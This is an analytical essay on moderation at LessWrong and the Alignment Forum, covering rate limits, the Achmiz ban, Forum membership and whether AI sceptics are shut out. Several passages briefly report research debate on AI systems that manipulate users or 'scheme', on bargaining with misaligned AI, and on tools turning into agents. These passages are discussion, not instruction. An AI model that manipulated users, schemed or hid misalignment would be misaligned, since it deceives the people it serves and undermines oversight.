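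Getting out of the limits takes longer. The weekly limit depends on the past month's writing, so it lapses if the user posts nothing for 30 days. Arnold designed it that way because otherwise someone with very low karma could hardly recover. But the user's recent karma is still −38, which allows one comment every three days, and each new comment pushes the oldest one out of the last 20. The oldest are the ones people liked, so if his new comments also earn 2 each, his recent karma stays at −38 for the first 12 of them. He reaches one comment a day only after the 15th, about six weeks later. One comment that earned 30 would get him there at once, as would several good comments under a post of his own, if anyone read it.

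The limits don't depend on what he argued, and eight rude comments on any other subject would have put him in the same position. But if people downvote civil comments because they disagree with them, the limits restrict how much dissenters can write. Arnold says this does happen, though he thinks it is seldom the real explanation, because in his experience good contrarian writing usually gets upvotes.

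### The trouble with counting downvoters

Arnold required several different downvoters so that one angry person, or a few friends, couldn't get someone limited. The user bhauth soon complained that this protection had failed in his case. In a sarcastic list of tips for commenters, he wrote that one strong downvote on each of a few replies, all from the person being answered, could be enough to get someone limited. He advised people not to answer poor comments on their posts, and to use up their allowance on comments nobody would vote on, to push the bad scores out of the last 20.

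Arnold looked into it and agreed that the threshold "isn't good enough". People who write a lot collect downvoters even when most readers like their writing, so a prolific commenter has usually met the requirement already. Suppose such a commenter has recent karma of 8, and four people have each downvoted something he wrote. An opponent with 10,000 karma, whose strong vote is worth 9 points, strongly downvotes one reply. The commenter's recent karma falls to −1, which limits him to one comment an hour and three a day. A second strong downvote lowers it to −10, which limits him to one comment a day.

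Arnold told bhauth that the system probably shouldn't have been limiting him. Arnold suggested a separate button for saying that someone should write less, with the software counting only the people who pressed it. bhauth thought people wouldn't use it objectively, and that few would read enough of someone's history to judge. He would have preferred that strong votes count for less, and that the window be based on the number of votes a person had received instead of their last 20 items.

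The flaw matters most to people who argue a minority position at length. Their many replies draw many downvoters, and they are replying to regulars whose votes carry more weight. One commenter calculated that a user who normally earns 2 points a comment would hit the hourly limit after two comments averaging about −19, which could happen to anyone who took the unpopular side of a controversy in a busy thread. Supporters can't easily get the limit lifted either. When a limited user mentioned that sympathisers had gone back through years of his comments upvoting them, Arnold warned that this might be voter fraud, which the team might punish with a ban.

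It is unclear how many people the limits affect. Habryka told bhauth's critics and supporters that he thought it was very few, but that he should double-check. A user whose account no longer exists replied that he had waited seven days to post that comment, and that he believed one person was responsible. Habryka found that no single person had caused the user's recent low scores, but said a limit that harsh after a single exchange seemed quite bad and promised to raise it with the team. Voters sided with the moderators' critics here, giving Habryka's estimate a score of −12 and Achmiz's remark that the limits created "extremely bad incentives" a score of 28.

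Limiting even a few people can deter others. As Habryka acknowledged, someone who sees a regular lose his ability to reply may decide not to join the argument. The EA Forum later adopted the same automatic limits, and a user there worried about "near-banning those with unpopular views". He proposed limiting people only if about two-thirds of the votes on their writing were negative, which would greatly reduce the effect of a few strong votes.

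### The run of limits in spring 2024

Moderators also limit people by hand. On 4 April 2024 a user asked on the site, "What's with all the bans recently?" The bans were rate limits, most of which he thought lasted three weeks. A year earlier, moderators had limited him to one comment a day while checking newish users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma. Arnold, a moderator, told him that his average was now 0.9 and had been lower when they set the limit. Arnold found that many of those comments contained little argument and were slightly aggressive. The user pointed out that 99 of his comments had scored above 5, and that a brand-new account would have had more freedom than he did. Another member asked the team to be lenient with him, because his confidence that he knew how to build advanced AI represented "an important and underrepresented view".

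In his 2024 post, he went through about 15 limited users and tried to guess why each was on the list. He had expected to find that the moderators, who in his words belonged to the "doomer" side, were silencing people who disagreed about AI, but he wrote that this explanation didn't hold. He marked four of the users as doomers and noted no opinion about AI for most of the others. He attributed one limit to a heavily downvoted comment about AI that he thought reasonable, and another to an unpopular post defending religion. He still complained that nearly everyone listed was trying to contribute and that nobody had told them what they had done wrong.

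That list is good evidence against the claim that moderators were limiting only AI optimists. It doesn't show that optimists and pessimists were equally likely to be limited, because that depends on how many of each were writing and how well. He also left out several users with negative total karma, whose limits he considered obvious.

A moderator, kave, explained how people had got onto the list. The team was trying a rule that flagged anyone who had received several downvotes (five, as he remembered it) from users with more than 1,000 karma on comments that already had negative scores. He and Habryka reviewed each flagged case and applied a limit in 60% of them. He didn't think the rule had an amazing record so far, and agreed that the team should perhaps have built a way to explain the limits to the people affected.

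The rule gives established users a large say in who comes up for review. If they tend to share one view of AI, people who reject it will be reviewed more often even if their comments are no worse. The review can correct for this only if the reviewers judge fairly, and Habryka's own opinions about AI risk could affect his judgment.

He replied that he watches himself for this, and ends up with a higher standard for limiting people he disagrees with than people he agrees with. He is comfortable judging how someone reasons but thinks he has no mandate to enforce his own conclusions, and he asked users to complain if they saw him do it. He also said that effort doesn't count, that harmless but uninteresting comments are a reason for a limit, and that he owes established users an explanation but owes new users very little. In his experience, feedback rarely improved a commenter, especially the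 second or third time.

Habryka's account of his own fairness seems sincere, but it is a self-assessment. The line he draws is also hard to apply, because whether someone reasons badly about AI is often part of what the two sides are arguing about. A moderator convinced that AI is very dangerous may see a failure to take the risk seriously as bad reasoning, and believe he is judging only the method.

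Several limited users said that the limits drove people off. One wrote that he had stopped taking part because of his limit, and that he had been neither ignorant nor acting in bad faith but just didn't fully agree. The user who started the thread noticed that many people under a limit never wrote the 20 more comments that would have replaced the bad ones. Habryka preferred limits to bans partly because a limited user can still write under his own posts and complain about the decision. Those options help people who stay, but a newcomer with no readers has less reason to stay.

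### The case of Said Achmiz

Achmiz is a long-standing user who built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, and a website that hosts Yudkowsky's early essays. He is known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, and for persisting when their answer doesn't satisfy him. The team had been in dispute with him since it relaunched LessWrong. In about 2017, one moderator warned him that he had to change or face a ban. He replied that he would rather leave, but he neither changed nor left. In 2018, Pace gave him an official warning for making authors explain a great deal while doing little in return.

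In April 2023 a quarrel between Achmiz and Sabien spread over several posts. Arnold said the two had perhaps drawn more complaints than any other users since the relaunch. He suspended both until they agreed on terms with the team, and the moderators then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold also wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, that he usually followed rules the team spelled out, and that his resistance to fashionable ideas was valuable. One of Achmiz's supporters did not object to limits tied to recent karma or to a particular thread, but called a restriction designed for one man arbitrary persecution.

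On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) explained the decision by describing how arguments with Achmiz usually went. Achmiz would open with a short question that seemed to accuse the author of negligence, then dismiss the author's long answer. If anyone asked what standard he was applying, he would deny that he was judging the author at all. Habryka guessed that answering such a comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it, so one persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, whether or not the author's work is good. By the third or fourth reply most readers had stopped voting, and a few very active users and the moderators set the scores. Authors took those scores for the opinion of the whole site, and Habryka thought many then gave up posting.

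Habryka also argued that misconduct which is easy to deny needs a heavier penalty. To deter an offence, the penalty has to exceed the offender's gain divided by the chance of catching him, so a moderator who can prove one case in ten needs a penalty more than ten times the gain. But the vagueness that makes an offence hard to prove also makes it easy to accuse an innocent person of it, and the formula does not account for false accusations. Habryka decided the case alone. He had considered a panel of judges but concluded that its members would have little stake in the outcome. Anyone who wanted to take the matter further would have to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

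Habryka said that milder measures had failed. Achmiz rejected a request to stop implying that authors owed him answers. When the team encouraged authors to bar him from their posts, he said that anyone who did so was acting in bad faith and deserved censure. He behaved better for a few months after the 2023 limit and then returned to his earlier behavior.

Zack M. Davis replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) that authors' complaints about Achmiz, as Habryka reported them, did not include that he was wrong. One of Habryka's examples was a 2018 exchange in which Achmiz disputed a claim that a post about yeast had taught its readers enough to make cider. Achmiz cited instructions according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka treated the reply as more insinuation. Davis objected that Habryka never asked whether it was correct, since if it was, the author and readers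 had learned something. Davis also argued that authors who disliked Achmiz could bar him from their own posts, which would leave everyone else free to argue with him. Achmiz maintained that he and the moderators disagreed about how to run a forum, and that Habryka had described this disagreement as a failure to learn.

Davis is right that Habryka mostly didn't address whether the criticisms were true. But a critic who is usually correct can still make the site worse by driving away people whose work readers value. The weak point in Habryka's case is the evidence that Achmiz drove such people away. Habryka relied on years of private conversations and complaints, which other people can't examine. He named one author, Benjamin Hoffman, who had left after conflicts that included Achmiz. Hoffman has described Achmiz as rude and poor at choosing what to be rigorous about, while crediting his work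 on GreaterWrong. Eleven days after the ban, another user was still asking on the site which top authors Achmiz had driven away.

Habryka's stated grounds for the ban were Achmiz's manner and its effect on other writers. None of his reasons concern AI, so the case is almost no evidence of how LessWrong treats people who doubt that AI is dangerous. It is relevant to criticism of the community's own rules, because Achmiz's campaign against authors who used their power to bar him partly led to the ban. Habryka objected to pressure on individual authors and says users may argue openly for different norms. But a person who thinks it is wrong for authors to shut out critics will sometimes say so about a particular author, and a moderator then has to decide whether that is an argument or a threat. Habryka wrote that moderators need the authority to police the "vibe" of comments without always being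 able to point to the offending words, which leaves users who want to dissent safely with little guidance.

The argument about the ban stayed visible on the site. By September 2026 Habryka's announcement had 263 karma and 419 comments, and Davis's rebuttal had 70 karma and 93 comments, according to *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject. The team had also been unusually patient with Achmiz. Habryka estimated that he had personally spent around a hundred hours on him almost every year, and said the websites Achmiz built had very substantially raised the threshold for banning him. A stranger who argued the same way about AI would not get that leniency, and the automatic limits could restrict him to one comment a week before any moderator had read what he wrote.

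## Who may write on the Alignment Forum, and whether sceptics are among them

People can write freely on the Alignment Forum only after its administrators decide to trust them, whereas LessWrong lets nearly anyone start writing and restricts some people later.

### What members can do

Members can post without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the Forum, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (August 2021). Their votes also determine the Forum's own karma, marked with the Greek letter omega (Ω). LessWrong displays this score next to its ordinary karma, while the Forum displays only its own. A LessWrong user whose votes carry a lot of weight therefore cannot affect a post's Forum score unless they are also a Forum member.

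That gives a small group a lot of influence. In 2021 the team put the membership at 50 to 100 people and wrote that it would not grow quickly. The AI Alignment Forum still gives that range, but it is probably out of date, because the same page lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, among the organisations whose researchers make up the membership. Developers agreed long ago that the page's reading list for newcomers was outdated, but the old list is still there. The present number of members isn't public.

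The team says it will probably offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see a person's writing. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough, even for someone doing "really great work". The team recommends posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong and letting members promote it. In 2021 the members were researchers at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), along with their collaborators.

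Most people who have written on the Forum are not members. By August 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. If "several hundred" means at least 300, then at least two-thirds of those researchers were non-members, even if every member had written something. So we can infer very little about whether a sceptic is a member from a post they wrote on the Forum.

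The team's rule of thumb is that a thought belongs on the Forum if a researcher would raise it at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. During the beta test, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of writing, on a scale where 3 meant every month or two and 4 meant every week or two. New theoretical research of the kind MIRI does scored 4.4, discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1, discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI 3.3, and most forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive 2.2.

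These answers are mildly encouraging for critics. The users wanted to read about the assumptions behind research programmes almost as often as they wanted new research, and an attack on those assumptions would have fit that interest. They would have been less interested in an argument about when powerful AI will arrive, whether it predicted two years or decades. However, all 34 had joined a beta test for alignment researchers, and it is easier to say that one wants to read about background assumptions than to welcome an attack on one's own.

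### How LessWrong writing reaches the Forum

The rules let any member promote anything on LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, but a few people do most of the promoting. One member was surprised to hear an administrator describe members as curators, since he had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post. The administrator replied that a few users do almost all the promoting and most do very little.

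Another administrator told a different user that any member could move a comment, but only eight people could move a post by a non-member. Other members could only suggest posts to move. The eight were Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI; Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and Richard Ngo, who have all worked at DeepMind; and Habryka, Pace and a moderator called Vaniver, who had the final say.

The user who had asked was unhappy that someone had promoted his comparison of decision theories while several posts he thought more relevant to alignment had stayed on LessWrong. He couldn't tell whether all eight people had read those posts and turned them down or whether nobody had looked. One of the people who could promote posts told him it was definitely the second. That person promoted posts "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure of ever having promoted one without knowing about it before publication.

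People hear about a post before publication because they know the author or have read a draft. If most promotions happen that way, a stranger's post can miss the Forum even though nobody objects to its content. AI optimists with friends among alignment researchers would then fare better than pessimists without them.

Comments can also reach the Forum through replies. When a member marks a reply to a LessWrong comment for the Forum, the software moves the original comment there too. The administrator guessed that most promoted comments got there this way. A sceptic's comment may therefore appear on the Forum because a member wanted to answer it, possibly to say that it was wrong. This still helps debate, since the Forum's readers see both the objection and the reply.

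### Three applications and no answer

In 2021 Peter Hase, a doctoral student, published a complaint about the membership rules, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. He had tried to join while writing a long review of research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He applied through the website twice in 2020, adding details about his research and doctorate the second time, but heard nothing. In December his co-author, Owen Shen, who was already a member, contacted a moderator for him. The moderator suggested posting the review to LessWrong, from where the moderators could promote it to the Forum. Hase and Shen declined, since Shen could post it there himself.

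Hase then applied a third time and again got no reply. He learned only in April 2021, after Shen had asked again, that people mostly become members by posting on LessWrong until the team promotes them. The review appeared under Shen's account with Hase listed as co-author. Hase couldn't answer comments on his own work, so Shen handled them. After the review came out, a moderator told Shen that the team would not make Hase a member. Nobody was responsible for such decisions at the time.

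Hase asked the team to publish its standards and to have moderators whom applicants could reach. He worried that the Forum would look like "an old boys' club", because membership depended so much on trust and he had only got answers through a friend. He also thought that academics would take AI safety less seriously if they found out they couldn't join in. By his account, candidates for professorships already avoided talking about long-term AI safety in their job talks, because they expected it to cost them the offer. (In that setting, the person worried about AI was the dissenter.)

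An administrator who was then managing the LessWrong team apologised. He said the team used the form on the website as information for occasional rounds of invitations, not really as an application, and that the form already warned people that very few would get in. He explained that the bar was so high because every member can decide what appears on the Forum, which makes a member closer to a curator than to an author. The team "basically never" invites people unless it trusts them a lot and they have a long record of alignment work it considers good.

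He also defended the closed membership. When the team was planning the Forum, researchers told the team almost unanimously that they wouldn't take part in an open one, because the quality of open forums is so low. For them, he said, the restriction was nearly the whole value of the site. Anyone could still comment on LessWrong, and good comments there usually reached the Forum within a day. He called Hase's inability to answer comments a bug and promised to fix it that night.

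Hase asked whether his own record met the standard. The administrator said the team had considered it and decided it didn't yet. Hase would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But the administrator admitted that the team might have a blind spot about Hase's field. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues more easily than MIRI-style theorists, so the moderators had missed much of their work. If the policy changed, the administrator expected to "feel really silly" for having thought Hase fell short.

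Hase was not a sceptic about AI risk, and nothing suggests that the team disliked his opinions. The administrators tentatively admitted that they had undervalued his record because they knew his field less well. Critics of the Forum tend to confuse this kind of mistake with objections to a person's views. The administrators could make the same mistake with a sceptic whose best work had appeared at machine-learning conferences.

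### Whether the Forum is more closed than a journal

Much of the argument that followed was about the word "closed". The administrator thought the Forum compared well with academic publishing, because most journals have no comment sections and joining a conference's programme committee is at least as hard, and as opaque, as becoming a member of the Forum. The administrator also thought that writing a LessWrong post and perhaps messaging an admin was much less work than submitting a paper.

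Hase answered that anyone may submit a paper to a conference and reviewers will decide on it. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his post onto the Forum. He wanted to join a discussion directly, without having to post on what he saw as a site about rationality and hope that somebody noticed.

Rohin Shah agreed with the administrator on the facts but not on how academics would see them. Before this discussion, he hadn't thought of writing on LessWrong as submitting to the Forum, because he didn't think anyone was carefully deciding which posts to promote. He also said that conferences are less open than they look. In theory reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, but in practice authors have to follow customs that only insiders know, many of which have little to do with quality.

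Anonymous review would matter a good deal to dissenters, but the Alignment Forum doesn't have it. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can still dislike its conclusion, but they can't mark it down because the author has a reputation as a crank or belongs to an opposing camp. The Forum's members see the author's name on each post, and the team deliberately chooses members by reputation.

The website also made the Forum seem more closed to outsiders than it was under the rules. At the time, logged-out visitors saw a comment box under each Forum post. If they wrote something, pressed the button and logged in with a non-member's account, the box and their text vanished, and no message explained that they could post the same comment on LessWrong. The administrator hadn't known about the bug, and one member said that he had never noticed the FAQ. An academic who came to the Forum to disagree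 with a post might well have concluded that his comment was unwelcome.

Someone who helped design the system wrote that the idea was to keep standards very high, "and therefore opaque", while making membership matter as little as possible. He thought the second aim was obviously not being met. At first he defended closed membership because he expected an open Forum to fill with poor comments and thought closing it again would be harder than opening it. After reading the discussion, he was "fairly swayed" by Hase's case for direct access, though he didn't know how to provide it without a lot of extra work.

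### The review queue

The administrator said he had been considering for a while whether to let non-members submit to the Forum directly, but he gave several reasons against it. He expected most submissions to be unsuitable. People might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that the Forum would not take it, and he thought this kind of experience was a major source of resentment towards journals. He said explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff. He also rejected trial memberships, because people hate to lose something they already have.

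Hase thought that a short explanation would make people less angry than none, as long as they knew in advance how much to expect, for example from a policy that promised one sentence and no more. Later in the discussion, the administrator sketched a new system in which an administrator would review each submission within three business days. He thought the team could probably do this and give feedback, and said he would undo the change if it couldn't.

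In August 2021 the team opened a queue with those features. A non-member can now submit a post or comment on the Forum itself. The team decides within three days and gives at least a one-sentence explanation for any rejection. Meanwhile the text appears on LessWrong, where anyone can read and answer it and the team can see what members think of it. This also addresses the administrator's worry about wasted work, since a rejected author still gets readers.

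The queue almost certainly came out of Hase's complaint. The administrator was still arguing against a queue when the discussion began, and the one that opened a few months later matches both the administrator's three-day sketch and Hase's example of a one-sentence reason. The new FAQ also explains that members are "kind of like a curator", which Hase had said the team should state clearly. However, the FAQ doesn't mention Hase, and the team had thought about a queue before he wrote. He didn't get a published list of criteria, examples of successful candidates or an acceptance rate.

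The rules of the queue have not changed since. In August 2026 the AI Alignment Forum was still showing them to non-members in a notice, which addresses the complaint that visitors did not know how to take part. After someone submits, a second notice, *Congrats! Your contribution has been submitted!*, adds that the user's profile page lists any submissions still waiting for a decision. The team doesn't publish how many submissions it accepts, so outsiders can't check whether it turns down sceptical posts more often than others.

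Suppose a member of the Alignment Forum replies on a Monday to a comment by an AI optimist who isn't a member. Other members can add to the discussion on the Forum at once. The optimist's answer appears on LessWrong immediately, but it may not reach the Forum until three days later, when most people following the discussion there may have left. If the comment is on his own post and the team has promoted that post, he can answer on the Forum directly. The delay is the same for every non-member, but it hurts people with minority views more if fewer of them are members.

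LessWrong's moderators can also turn a newcomer away at the first post. One man submitted a proposal about a metric for AI alignment to LessWrong. A moderator replied that he did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post, and that he had not read it closely enough to judge it in detail. The man then raised it in an open thread and, by his account, was banned for this. He complained on the EA Forum about gatekeeping and echo chambers, and quoted the Alignment Forum's promise that consistent contributors might become members. A reader there found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, which is a sufficient reason to reject it, but he was still unable to start building the record that membership requires.

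### Whether sceptics are members

The FAQ doesn't list members, so outsiders can at best look for signs of membership among some well-known people who dispute strong pessimism.

Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah are the easiest cases. Both take the risk from AI seriously but are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and Christiano published a long list of disagreements with him in 2022. Christiano and Shah each wrote one of the four introductory series of posts that the FAQ recommends to people new to alignment. Christiano also wrote *What failure looks like*, one of three examples the FAQ gives of the Forum's top posts. Shah was for some time one of eight people who could move other people's posts to the Forum, which gave him more power than an ordinary member. Christiano is almost certainly a member. No administrator has said so, but the team wrote in 2021 that the membership consisted of researchers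 from ARC and similar organisations, and he was ARC's best-known researcher.

There is less evidence about four other people. The table gives their LessWrong karma, with Shah's for comparison, and the strong vote each would have under the April 2025 weights.

| Person | Karma on LessWrong | Strong vote | Signs of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 17,155 (May 2026) | 9 | Could move other people's posts to the Forum |
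| Turner | 19,839 (April 2025) | 9 | Four series of posts on the Forum, but no stated membership |
| Barnett | 10,514 (April 2025) | 9 | Comments on the Forum, but no stated membership |
| Pope | 4,900 (April 2025) | 7 | Posts on the Forum, but no stated membership |
| Belrose | 702 (March 2026) | 5 | Posts and 72 Forum karma, but no stated membership |

Alex Turner, who describes himself on his Forum profile as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is probably a member, because his four series of posts on the Forum are the kind of record the team says it wants. Some of his comments listed on the profile dissent sharply. In one he says that a paper about AI systems that manipulate users exaggerates its results, and that its examples do not show the "scheming" it claims to find. The researchers had told the models directly which users were easy to manipulate. In another he criticises people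 who set aside what they know about real AI systems and rely on "plausible but untested memes repeated from the early days of LessWrong".

So a person can say this on the Forum and have it displayed on his profile. But Turner doesn't dismiss the danger. In the same comments, he writes that he is already worried about AI systems whose users tell them to seek power, and he sketches an argument that developers could use to show that a particular system is safe. He uses other members' vocabulary to disagree with them about which risks are real and what evidence should count.

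Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more clearly AI optimists. Pope's Forum profile lists an essay disputing an argument for doom that draws on human evolution, his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, and an essay on scheming that he and Belrose cross-posted from the blog AI Optimists. It also lists summaries of alignment papers and a research agenda on keeping AI systems safe while they shape their own development. Belrose's profile includes the essay on scheming and a study of the chance of getting a given language model by choosing its internal settings at random.

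Either Pope was a member when he published these critiques, or a member or administrator promoted them to the Forum. Either way, the Forum did not shut out direct attacks on the case for doom. Belrose has 72 points of Forum karma, so members voted on her writing and the votes were positive overall. She may still not be a member, because anyone whose post reaches the Forum can earn karma there, and her total of 115 comments may include some that appear only on LessWrong.

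Matthew Barnett is the hardest to classify. In comments collected on the Forum as *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, he discusses offering a misaligned AI something in return for admitting this. He thinks such an offer works only if the AI believes that people will keep their word, so he suggests bringing AIs into the legal system. These comments may have reached the Forum only because members replied to them.

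Barnett's opinions also show how hard it is to sort people into camps. In a comment on the EA Forum, he put the probability that intelligent life goes extinct this century at around 1%. He was discussing the survival of intelligence that began on Earth, which might include AIs that outlived humanity, so we can't infer from this low figure that he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

Moderate sceptics have belonged to the Forum's inner circle, and critiques by at least some outright optimists have appeared there. It is unclear whether those optimists are members. All six people are prominent, so their cases can't show how the Forum treats optimists who aren't well known.

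### What selection by trust does to opinion

The admission process the administrators describe doesn't test applicants' opinions, but it could still produce a membership that leans one way, because it depends partly on existing members' enthusiasm for an applicant's work. People tend to be more excited by work that builds on what they already believe than by arguments that their research programme rests on a mistake.

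Requiring several members to be excited about a candidate can turn a small difference in their reactions into a much larger difference in who gets invited. Suppose ten members read each candidate's work, and the team invites anyone who excites at least three of them. A candidate who shares the usual assumptions has a 30% chance of exciting each reader, which gives him about a 62% chance of an invitation. An equally good sceptic has a 15% chance of exciting each reader, which gives him about an 18% chance of an invitation. This gap doesn't require hostility, only that each reader finds one kind of work somewhat less exciting. The team doesn't count votes like this, and real members influence one another, so the numbers only illustrate how a threshold behaves.

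The effect can reinforce itself, because new members help judge the next candidates. Through their promotions, they decide which LessWrong writers acquire the record that the administrators look for, and their votes determine what ranks highly on the Forum.

Early invitations also depended heavily on personal contact. An administrator once told a puzzled new member how he had got in. The administrator had gone through old applications and approved three or four people while the team was preparing for a blog-writing day at a summer programme run by MIRI. He said the usual routes were writing good comments that members promote, being known to him for good alignment work, or attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members. He found it hard to explain what made a comment good. MIRI's staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field, so its events are unlikely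 to have been full of people who thought alignment would be easy.

One member of the team wrote that when the Forum started, basically everyone working on alignment had read "the sequences", the essays by Yudkowsky that LessWrong grew out of. Now that the field was much bigger, he rather wished alignment researchers had another place to go. The team would then have more freedom to shape a culture and "a set of background assumptions" that would help people make progress and trust one another. He was talking about skills such as probability theory and the philosophy of science, and he didn't mind where people had learned them. He considered closing the Forum so that someone else could fill the gap, but it is still running.

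It is possible to want those skills without wanting Yudkowsky's conclusions, but both come from the same essays, so people who learned the skills there are more likely to have absorbed the conclusions too. A machine-learning researcher who learned probability theory at university may not know the vocabulary members use to discuss risk, and readers can take that for ignorance, sometimes correctly. In the discussion where the team member wrote this, a user complained that several posts had got too few votes. Another user replied that he had read one of them and it was bad. He thought its author didn't understand the arguments for AI risk, and he didn't want to keep repeating a debate with people who hadn't read the basic literature. The first user accepted this and took the post off his list.

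The team has also said it wants researchers to be able to trust that everything on the Forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". That is a sensible choice for a specialist site, and the researchers the team consulted wanted it. But it means that when a good sceptical post is left out because members aren't interested, the Forum is working roughly as its designers intended.

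The strongest counterargument is that the members disagree a great deal. People from MIRI share the site with people from OpenAI and DeepMind, who some at MIRI think are making the problem worse. The FAQ describes no procedure for removing members, so someone like Turner can join because of work that pessimists liked and then spend years disputing their arguments. Admission also doesn't depend on a single leader's approval, so a sceptic needs only some members to value his work.

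But the process almost automatically excludes sceptics who think that alignment is not a real problem, because membership requires a long record of alignment research and they have no reason to produce one. Pope and Belrose could get onto the Forum partly because alignment researchers find their technical work useful, whatever they think of their optimism. A professor who believes the whole subject rests on a confusion, which is a common opinion in machine learning, would have to contribute to the field for years before anyone invited him to post without review. Otherwise, he could submit his objection to the queue, where most of the people who decide whether the Forum needs it have made alignment their career.

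## Critiques by established figures

Moderators who defend LessWrong point to two critiques that did very well there. One is Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, and the other is Paul Christiano's 2022 critique of Yudkowsky's case that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Both writers already had a reputation among the people they criticised.

### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

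In 2012 Karnofsky was Co-Executive Director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (SI), now called MIRI. He had already written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed this off, but that SI was not a strong opportunity for donors. On 11 May 2012 he set out his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

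SI made an early version of the argument for catastrophe that most active users now accept. It thought someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years, so it wanted to work out in advance how to give such a system a "Friendly" goal, one compatible with what humans want.

Karnofsky thought that even a Friendly AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the Singularity Institute had built one and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety. If the institute then switched it on, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the goal might be terrible in a way nobody had foreseen, or the system might have a false picture of the world, and nobody could have tested the theory first.

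He also accused SI of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action would best serve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in that process would lead it to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could be made to, and that an AGI running as a tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He expected some people to object that a reckless developer would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, and replied that such a developer would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either.

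Finally, he doubted that SI's scenario would happen. He expected specialised AI to change the world so much before AGI arrived that earlier theories would be useless, and he put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or meaningless above 90%. If we treat his two estimates as successive conditions, they imply less than a 1% chance that SI's theory would both matter and work.

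He was just as blunt about the organisation, writing that it had few impressive endorsements, avoided testing itself against measurable goals, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money from SI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

Karnofsky severely criticised the community's main institution and its research programme, but he did not think that AI was safe. He considered an all-powerful agent more dangerous than SI did, because he thought careful design would hardly help. He also listed common doubts among outsiders, such as that AGI is too far off to matter, that it would be less powerful than SI believed, or that it might negotiate with people instead of attacking them. He wrote that he would find SI's case strong if those were the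 only objections.

### How readers and the Institute responded

By April 2025 the post had 330 karma and 1,274 comments, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. It ranked third among posts from 2012, behind two by the blogger Scott Alexander. Posts just outside that year's top 50 had about 100 karma on GreaterWrong. The post was not among the 50 highest-scoring of all time, each of which had at least 401 karma on GreaterWrong in late 2024 or early 2025. Strong votes did not exist until 2018, so its rank within 2012 is a fairer measure than its raw score. The Annual Review has covered only posts from 2018 onwards, so the post has not been eligible for it.

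Much of the praise in the comments under Karnofsky's post was for his manner. One reader was "blown away" by how eloquent and unconfrontational he was and said that SI desperately needed to hire someone like him. Luke Muehlhauser, SI's Executive Director, had read a draft. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He commented that when he took the job and phoned SI's advisers, most of them said nobody from SI had ever asked their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run SI and had known it. Another commenter thought these first replies sent the wrong signals, as if SI were bragging that it was no longer completely incompetent.

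Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser conceded less on AI. A commenter who was almost certainly Yudkowsky replied that calling a design a tool doesn't make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right, though he accepted that tools might be somewhat safer. A systems administrator wrote that he routinely builds a program to answer a question, then lets it act without him once its answers are reliable. He concluded that tools naturally turn into agents. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's long and complicated plan without understanding where it led. Both SI leaders had published full replies by September. In his, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser thanked Karnofsky for the clarity and substance of his objections.

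SI also had a practical reason to be gracious. Karnofsky had written that he would probably try to raise money for SI if somebody changed his mind. He also hoped that supporters who found his objections valid would move their support elsewhere if SI couldn't or wouldn't change. Neither statement would have carried much weight coming from an anonymous critic.

### Whether lesser-known critics had already made the same points

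One commenter thought the post's success proved the opposite of what the site's defenders believed. LessWrong then had two sections, Main and Discussion, and editors chose which posts to promote to Main. He said the community had known little of the same criticisms because earlier critical posts, by people without Karnofsky's credentials, had stayed in Discussion, where readers almost ignored them. In his view, Yudkowsky could hardly have dismissed a critic with Karnofsky's knowledge and reputation without proving the other critics right. Another commenter agreed that the critique mostly consisted of points that regulars raised quite often, and guessed that its main effect was to make people more willing to listen to Karnofsky if he ever changed his mind.

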